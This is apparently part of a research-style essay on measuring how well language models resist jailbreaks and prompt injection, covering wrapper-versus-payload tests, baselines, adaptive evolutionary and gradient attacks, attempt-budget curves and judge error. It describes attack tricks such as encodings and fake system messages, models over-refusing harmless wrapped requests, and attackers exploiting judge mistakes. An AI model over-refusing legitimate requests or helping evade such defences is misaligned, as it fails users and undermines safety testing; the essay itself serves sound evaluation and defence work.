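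Xu and colleagues conclude that newer models are more robust mainly because of better data, alignment and testing, not because they trained on the benchmark. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, that exposure to the benchmark doesn't account for the whole lead but could account for most of it. On HarmBench, the two newer models were 40.2 points better than the original older ones, and exposure alone produced a 27.9-point improvement, about 70% of that gap. The two newer models were also among the most robust that Xu and colleagues tested. In the survey's main comparison, attacks succeeded about 62% of the time against DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, which were no more robust than the older models.

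### Crossing the payload with the wrapper

A model can refuse an attack because it recognises the harmful request or because it recognises the wrapper. To find out which, testers can put harmful and harmless requests into the same wrapper and also send both without it. For the bookshop's assistant, the wrapper might be the story about the novelist's editor, the harmful request might ask for a novel's ending, and the harmless one might ask when the novel came out.

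Here are invented refusal rates for two assistants:

| Request | Assistant that recognises the wrapper | Assistant that recognises the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, wrapped | 97% | 94% |
| Harmless, plain | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless, wrapped | 70% | 4% |

An ordinary robustness test covers only the harmful wrapped requests, so it would rank the assistant that refuses 97% of them slightly higher. But that assistant also refuses 70% of customers who tell the editor story and ask only for a publication date. Inside the wrapper, it refuses harmful requests 27 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 90 points for the other assistant.

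Refusing a wrapper can be reasonable. If honest customers almost never tell the editor story, the shop will turn away few of them by refusing everyone who tells it. MLCommons similarly suggests that refusing prompts with known jailbreak features may make a model more resilient with little loss of usefulness. But this only protects against attackers who use a familiar wrapper. If the wrapper also has ordinary uses, the model will refuse legitimate requests. Li and colleagues found this problem in defences that rejected harmless prompts for containing certain words.

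The comparison works only if both requests have exactly the same wrapper. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a model's internal state, put each harmful request and its harmless partner into byte-identical wrappers. It tested each pair in ten wrappers, drawn from 257 jailbreak templates and four encodings, so that the result wouldn't depend on any single wrapper.

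The harmless request also has to be a good match. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers wrote harmless counterparts that kept the topic and answer format but removed the harmful aim. They had no independent check on these, and later found that one was still harmful and another was malformed. Removing both pairs changed the estimated effects by at most 0.81 percentage points, but two bad pairs could matter much more in a smaller test.

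Testers can't separate the payload from the wrapper unless they vary the payload. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published attack set whose prompts all contained essentially the same request and differed mainly in the strings added to it. A detector could do well on this set just by recognising that request. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests and tested them with and without the added strings. They reused the old strings without optimising them for the new requests, so the rebuilt set is a better test of what a detector recognises than of how effective the attack is.

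Piet and colleagues used the same idea to detect new jailbreaks. Their system separates a suspicious prompt's wrapper from its payload, combines the wrapper with other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. At the same false alarm rate, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the detector retrained every week. But their system was better at catching unfamiliar attacks, such as optimised strings.

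Refusal rates alone still don't show whether the wrapper confuses the model. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports two tests of this. The researchers sent 313 wrapped harmful requests to Dolphin, a model with no safety alignment, which would answer them with or without a wrapper. They also sent wrapped exam questions from MMLU to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse them. In both cases willingness to answer stayed the same, so any change in the answers came from the wrapper's effect on ability. The wrappers generally made the answers worse. Testers should therefore record both whether a model refuses the harmless wrapped request and whether it answers correctly.

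### Comparing each system with its own baseline

A model that gives unsafe answers to 20% of attack prompts may have been just as unsafe without the attacks. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, deals with this by testing every request twice, once plain and once as part of an attack. The system, the request, the settings and the judge stay the same. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

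RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

NVR, the non-violating response rate, is the share of responses that don't break the benchmark's safety rules. A gap of 10 points means the attacks made unsafe responses 10 points more common. Readers need the baseline as well as the gap, because a system that answers every harmful request and one that refuses every request both have a gap of 0.

The benchmark covers eight open models. Three are small, and five have more than 31 billion parameters. MLCommons chose 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and used 12 attacks. It left one attack out of the results because the judge couldn't assess it properly. Here are the unsafe response rates for four of the hazards and for all 11 together:

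| Hazard | Plain requests | Under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The systems were safest on plain requests about violent crimes and weapons, and these hazards also had the largest gaps. Under attack, the rates for all 11 hazards were between about 15% and 23%, so the form of the attack seems to have mattered more than the subject. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time on average. Encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the text succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

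Some of the baselines rest on very few failures. The 1.56% baseline for violent crimes is three unsafe responses out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight systems. The overall gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but that version used different systems, requests, attacks and judges, so the fall to 7.57 isn't evidence that models improved.

The gap also varied widely between systems. The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the mean for the five large ones was close to 0. One of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped to generate and select the attacks, which may have made its gap larger. Among the large models, GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, so their responses were safer under attack than on plain requests.

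A system that judged only the harm in a request would refuse it equally often with and without a wrapper, so its gap would be 0. The negative gaps for those three systems suggest that the wrapper itself changed the systems' behaviour or the judge's verdicts. MLCommons lists four possible explanations: the systems were genuinely robust, they couldn't understand the altered prompts, they refused because they recognised the jailbreak, or the judge misread unusual responses. MLCommons says it can't tell from its results which explanation is right.

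Chance and the choice of requests may also have contributed. If a system's true unsafe rate on requests like these is 10%, a sample of 264 has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. MLCommons kept only requests that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 systems when asked without a wrapper. This selection could raise the baseline and shrink the gap.

Crossing payloads with wrappers could decide between the main explanations, because they predict different results:

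| Explanation | Harmful request in wrapper | Harmless request in wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises harm | Refusal | Correct answer |
| The system recognises the wrapper | Refusal | Refusal |
| The system can't follow the prompt | Confused answer | Confused answer |
| The judge misses harmful answers | Harmful answer that people can identify | Correct answer |

Testers would need to do this separately for each attack family. A system might recognise role-play wrappers but fail to understand encoded prompts, and an average over both would be hard to interpret. MLCommons says its future work may test refusals caused by the jailbreak separately from refusals caused by the hazard. People would also need to check a sample of responses, since the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in a comparison with human labels.

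### Training matched models

All of these designs test what a finished model does. To find out whether alignment itself makes a model robust, researchers would have to control the training.

Researchers could start with two copies of one model and teach both to follow instructions and refuse plainly harmful requests. One copy would then train on alignment data, such as examples of honest and careful conduct with the reasons for it. The other would train on the same amount of neutral conversation. Neither copy's training would include attack prompts. The researchers would then develop new attacks for each copy, using the same methods and number of attempts. They shouldn't reuse one copy's attacks on the other, because attacks often work best on the model they were designed for.

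Both copies need the basic refusal training. Otherwise, the copy without alignment data would answer harmful requests when asked plainly, and its high "attack success rate" would not measure the effect of the attacks. The researchers should also compare the copies only on requests that both refuse when asked plainly.

This design rules out the possibility that alignment and robustness occur together only because some companies do more of every kind of safety training. OpenAI's beneficial-trait study is only a partial example, because some of its trait conversations had adversarial framing and it used a fixed set of hostile prompts.

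Alignment data might also make a model more cautious without making it better at recognising harm. A third copy, trained only to refuse more often, would help separate these effects. If it resisted attacks as well as the aligned copy and refused as many harmless requests, caution alone could explain the aligned copy's resistance.

The test also has to be large enough. If attacks succeed at rates p₁ and p₂ on the two copies, the number of independent requests needed for each copy is about

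n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success rate without alignment data | Success rate with alignment data | Requests per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 79 |
| 40% | 30% | 354 |
| 40% | 35% | 1,468 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 903 |

With 100 requests and a starting rate of 40%, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more. Testing both copies on the same requests usually reduces the number needed, because it removes some of the variation in difficulty.

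Putting each request in many wrappers provides less information than using the same number of independent prompts. If researchers put 100 requests in ten wrappers each, and the results for the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 270 independent ones.

Testing on thousands of requests can't make up for training only one pair of models. Two models trained on identical data can differ because of random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. If this makes the attack success rate vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 10-point effect would take at least four runs for each kind of model, and detecting a 5-point effect would take about 16. Researchers could do this with small models, but they would have to show that the result also holds for large ones.

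## Adaptive attackers, attempt budgets and checks on the attack itself

A held-out attack may be new to a model, but the tester often wrote it without seeing how that model responds. Real attackers can see how a defence responds and change their prompts until one succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted in this way. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

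### The loop behind an adaptive attack

In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes prompts, scores each one by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising, and uses them to update the method for writing new ones.

Suppose a customer tries three stories on the bookshop's assistant. The assistant flatly refuses the first two. The third also fails, but the assistant reveals that the last chapter takes place on a boat, so the customer writes new versions of that story. A test using a static attack set would have recorded three failures and stopped.

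The loop depends on a score that shows progress. If the assistant gave the same reply to every failed attempt, the customer couldn't tell which story had come closest. So one of the automated attacks used a second model to rate each failed attempt from 1 to 10.

The researchers ran the loop in four ways. The first was gradient search, the method behind GCG. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a language model wrote attacks and was rewarded in training for the ones that scored well. The third was evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts that had done well, with up to 800 queries to the target. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

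These are the results of the automated attacks:

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
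| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a hidden test instruction still works | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents, had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign. On the same benchmark, evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker had a description of it, so the defence had depended partly on secrecy.

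The evolutionary search produced prompts that used encodings, other languages, unusual formats and false system messages, all of which earlier work had described. The researchers noticed no completely new kind of trick. The defences failed because the search adapted familiar tricks to each defence.

The competition and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

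The study shows that an attacker with plenty of resources can break these defences, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. The results don't rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. They also left out defences in which the system plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on these were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The 12 defences therefore don't represent every approach, though planning in advance suits only some tasks.

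Newer models show a similar difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, Franco (2026) made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against the two models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the harmful answers came from attacks that revised their prompts. A panel of three judge models confirmed 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, which the attacker found within one or two revisions. Franco calls the models "reliably breakable", which is too strong for single attempts, since both models resisted most attacks.

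### Success as a curve

Someone deciding whether to use a defence needs to know how much effort it takes to break, as well as whether anyone can break it. *The Attacker Moves Second* contains some evidence on this. PIGuard and MELON are both breakable, but they slowed attackers down. Where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. In one scenario of the human competition, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked against a version of the same model from 11.1% to 0.4%.

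A single success rate can't show this, so testers should report a curve:

S(k) = share of targets that the attacker breaks within k attempts

Evaluators can plot the attack success rate against the number of attempts, hours of work or money spent. Two defences that both fail within 1,000 attempts may have very different attack success rates after ten attempts.

Anthropic reported three points on such a curve, at 1, 10 and 15 attempts, in the system card (a safety document) it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. They come from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections against AI agents. The table gives the results for 1 and 15 attempts. Its last column, which isn't in the card, shows what 15 attempts would achieve if each had the same independent chance of success.

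| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series, had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The observed figure is about half that, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose 78% of scenarios are impossible to break and each attempt on the other 22% has a 14% chance of working. The average success rate for one attempt is then still 3.1%, but 15 attempts break about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the rest, or just under 20% overall.

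More generally, if p is the chance of success per attempt and varies between targets, then

E[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ᵏ

The two sides are equal only if every target is equally hard or k is 1. Some repeated attempts on an easy target are wasted because the attacker has already broken it.

Another test in the same system card shows how unevenly an attacker's successes can be spread across targets. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use tasks against Opus 5 and succeeded 0.54% of the time, or about 15 times in 2,800. All of those successes came from one task. If they had been spread evenly, the attacker would have succeeded about once in every 185 attempts on each task, and so at least once on most of the 14.

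A developer therefore can't predict from a single-attempt rate what a persistent attacker will achieve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an earlier model on a different benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual rate was close to this at ten attempts, then rose more slowly, but it was still rising at 100.

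### What the July 2026 figures measure

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built the benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and government institutes in the UK and US. Participants in a competition wrote attacks for 28 scenarios, and the final set contains 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, and that would tend to favour those models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results aren't comparable with the rest because participants had used that model to develop the attacks.

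People developed these attacks adaptively, but the benchmark is a static set, and nobody revised the prompts in response to Opus 5. Anthropic describes the environments in its separate browser test as "never seen during training", but does not say this about the benchmark. Gray Swan had also published an earlier competition of the same kind, so any developer could have trained on similar attacks. The low rate for Opus 5 is good evidence that it resists these attacks, but weaker evidence that it resists new ones.

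The models rank differently in the system card's other tests. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario in the coding test and ten in the browser test. All four models could reason before acting and had no extra safeguards.

| Model | Fixed attacks, success within 15 attempts | Coding scenarios broken | Browser scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 11 of 129 |
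| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 did worst of the four on the fixed attacks and best on the other two tests. Mythos 5 did well on the fixed attacks, but attackers broke it in more than half of the browser scenarios. The tests differ in tasks and number of attempts as well as attacks, so adaptation may not explain the changes in rank. But a developer who used the fixed attacks to choose between the two models for browsing would have picked Mythos 5, which attackers broke far more often.

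Even the coding test wasn't fully adaptive. Gray Swan's attacking system, Shade, had learned on an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. If that earlier set included Opus 4.8, the attacks would have been better suited to Opus 4.8 than to Opus 5, and the improvement from one to the other would look larger than it was.

Anthropic argues that in another way these tests are harsher than real life, because the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times without anyone noticing. This is reasonable for an attacker who hides one instruction in a web page and hopes an agent reads it, but it applies less to someone who can buy access to the same product and practise on a private copy of the page.

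Developers can also add protection outside the model. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which screen incoming text and block dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The table shows results for the models without these safeguards, so it is the better guide for a company that uses the model without them.

### Measuring expert time

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort for human attackers, who may think for an hour between prompts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system, using a weakness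 that was already public. Breaking the later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

This roughly fortyfold increase comes from comparing two systems on one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the head of UK AISI's red team (the group that simulates attackers) says that breaking the same model on other subjects took closer to 10 minutes. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours for their latest models. UK AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Among the models in one public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

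More recently, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The six-hour figure isn't part of the earlier trend from 10 minutes to seven hours, because it concerns a different kind of misuse.

Expert time is useful because a company can compare it with the time real attackers might spend. But it varies from expert to expert, so one success gives little idea of how long another person would take. It also measures only how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others only need to copy it, until the company fixes the weakness.

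Automation could make hours of human work a misleading measure too. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does most of the searching, testers should also report how many queries it made and how much the computing cost.

### Checking that the attack works

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues tested attacks on cases guaranteed to have a solution. A simpler check, known as a positive control, is to run the same attack on a model with no added defence. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

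*The Attacker Moves Second* includes this check. Here are some of its results on AgentDojo:

| System | Static attack | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who added Spotlighting and then measured a success rate of 0% would have learned nothing about Spotlighting. The search is a better test, but it also failed in a quarter of the GPT-5 Mini scenarios without a defence, so the defences don't explain all of its failures on the defended versions.

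The control also suggests that the researchers were too sweeping in concluding that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. Their conclusion fits Gemini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate only from 100% to 99%. But on GPT-5 Mini the rate fell from 75% to 47%, which is more than chance differences between 80 test cases would easily explain. The researchers believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. The search's results also varied a lot from run to run, which could explain part of the fall.

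*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks that researchers used when testing image classifiers. The first is that an attack with more computing power should do at least as well as one with less. The second is that an attack with no limit on how far it can change the picture should always succeed, since it can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and if it fails, something is wrong with the test.

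The check with more computing power carries over to language models fairly easily, but the unlimited attack doesn't, because an attacker who can already write any prompt has no further limit to remove. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks may fail even with this freedom unless people put in considerable effort. Testers therefore need models they know are breakable, such as an undefended version or a copy with a deliberately planted weakness. However, an attack that finds planted weaknesses may still miss those that arise naturally.

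### Checking the judge

An attack can also appear to succeed because the judge is wrong. If a is the true attack success rate, r the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

measured rate = a × r + (1 − a) × f

When attacks rarely succeed, false alarms can make up most of the measured successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge, JADES, agreed with people on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and had a false alarm rate of 5.8%. On a perfectly robust model with similar responses, it would report an attack success rate of 5.8% instead of 0%. If its errors were independent, 15 attempts per target would produce at least one false success on 59% of targets.

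A judge with high accuracy can still have this problem. On the other dataset, which excluded plain refusals, JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but about 35% of the responses it marked as successful attacks were failures. It also missed some real successes, so the errors partly cancelled out. The published rates imply that it counted about 85 successes among 330 responses, where people had found 73. A tester who compared only these totals might overrate the judge.

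The study found JADES to be the best judge, but this result calls for some caution because the team that created JADES also built one of the two datasets. Its first place on the other dataset is more convincing. Both datasets are in English, and most of the models that produced the responses are old.

An adaptive attacker makes judge error worse. If the attacker uses the judge's verdict as its score, it will search for the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attack on StruQ had to make the model write a particular phrase. When the researchers let the attacker choose the phrase, it learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to keep repeating it. The score rose because of this general tendency of language models, so the increase showed little about the defence. For this reason, the researchers manually checked the successful attacks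 behind their main results.

Testers can reduce the problem by using one judge to guide the attack and another to score the results, and by having people review a sample of successes and failures. A panel of judges, like Franco's, helps most when its members make different mistakes. Three models trained on similar data may all count the same confident but useless answer as a successful attack.

### The case for simpler goals

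Schwinn and colleagues think the difficulty with judges points to a larger mistake in how researchers set up these tests. Image classifiers had the clear goal of giving the right label, yet later tests broke most of their proposed defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Tests of language models mix robustness with disagreements about what a model should do. For instance, some jailbreak benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some models have no rule against it and will do it when asked plainly. A high failure rate for such a model reflects its developers' choices, not the strength of an attack.

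They propose that researchers divide the problem into parts with clear measures of success, test different kinds of harm separately, and work on open models so others can repeat the results. They also want shared benchmarks and public leaderboards, and less emphasis on breaking the newest commercial model, which may change before anyone can check that the attack worked.

Prompt injection suits this approach well because a program can check whether an agent sent an email to the wrong address without judging how harmful the email was. For the bookshop, testers could give the assistant a random password to protect instead of a novel's ending. A program could then check whether the reply contains the password.

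The password test is less realistic than a test with spoilers. An assistant may protect a password perfectly and still give away a plot through a series of hints, because recognising hints takes judgement that matching a password doesn't. Developers could also build a filter that blocks the exact password but does nothing to stop spoilers. Schwinn and colleagues accept that broad assessments still matter and offer simpler tests as a complement. Researchers could sensibly use the password test to compare attacks or find out why a defence fails, then check the main findings on real spoilers with human judges.

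Their recommendation of shared benchmarks has another cost. A fixed public test makes results comparable, but it also gives every developer the same target.

### When the adaptive attack becomes the target

An adaptive attack is a demanding test partly because developers haven't trained against it. If it becomes the standard test, they have good reasons to include it in training, as in robust optimisation. That can make a model safer, but the attack then becomes a poor test of the finished model, because training aimed to lower the attack's success rate.

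Anthropic stopped reporting results on Gray Swan's previous benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The scores alone can't show whether the models had become more robust in general or had only learned to resist that style of attack.

Developers' routine security work has a similar effect. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The company also reproduces jailbreaks that people report, fixes them and tests again. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests include attacks that OpenAI used while improving Astra, part of the gain reflects fixes for known attacks rather than resistance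 to new ones. OpenAI also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, which is a better test of that resistance if Astra's training didn't use them.

New human attackers are the most direct remedy. They can invent approaches that no training loop has covered, and in the 2025 competition they found attacks that the automated search missed. But they are expensive, their skill varies, and progress is hard to measure when the group changes each year. In that competition, the share of submissions that beat Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organisers added the PromptGuard filter. A filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier, so the change probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had.

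Testers can also train a new automated attacker against the finished model. This is easier to repeat, and they can keep the budget the same for every model. Tseng and colleagues did this with the Go program KataGo, and their new attacker beat a version that had learned to defeat all the earlier attackers. Testers must train a new attacker for each model, because one trained against older models will mostly look for those models' weaknesses. Even a new attacker may miss the same weaknesses as the attackers used in the model's training if both start from the same language model or use the same scoring method.

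Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to stop when the results look good, but they need enough access to attack the system properly. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. A failed attack with this access is more informative than one by an outsider who sees only refusals.

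But outside evaluators usually report their findings to the developer, who then fixes the problems. Their attacks become part of the next model's training or testing, and the regress continues. The fixed version may also have had no outside testing. The Decoder reports that after UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

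The remedies work best together and in sequence. Outsiders start testing only after the developer has finished the model and its safeguards, and they use newly trained attackers and people who haven't tested it before. They publish the curve for that version before the developer uses the attacks to improve it. A sealed attack set can provide the year-to-year comparison that fresh attackers can't.

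### Why a test can refute robustness but not prove it

A claim of robustness covers every attack that a threat model allows, so one working attack refutes it, provided that the judge scored the attack correctly and the attacker kept to the limits. Failed attacks cannot establish the claim, however many there are, because the next attacker may try something different. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

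Failed attacks can still support a narrower claim. Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards withstood attacks in all 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that attackers could break fewer than about 2.3% of such scenarios. This bound applies only to similar scenarios and the same attackers with ten attempts each, so a better attacker could succeed more often.

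A proof would have to come from how a system works. Researchers have proved limits on how much small changes to a picture can affect some image classifiers, but Schwinn and colleagues explain that these methods scale badly and that the problem is harder for language models. The security writer Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, though defences are getting much better in specific cases. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim concerns jailbreaks, and that a different design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

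Defences that make an agent plan before it reads untrusted text are a partial example of such a design. If the agent has already fixed its list of actions, a hidden instruction on a web page can't add another, however it is worded, and that guarantee doesn't depend on having tested every wording. But the page can still supply false information for an action already on the list, and the agent can't use this defence when it has to read the page to decide what to do next.
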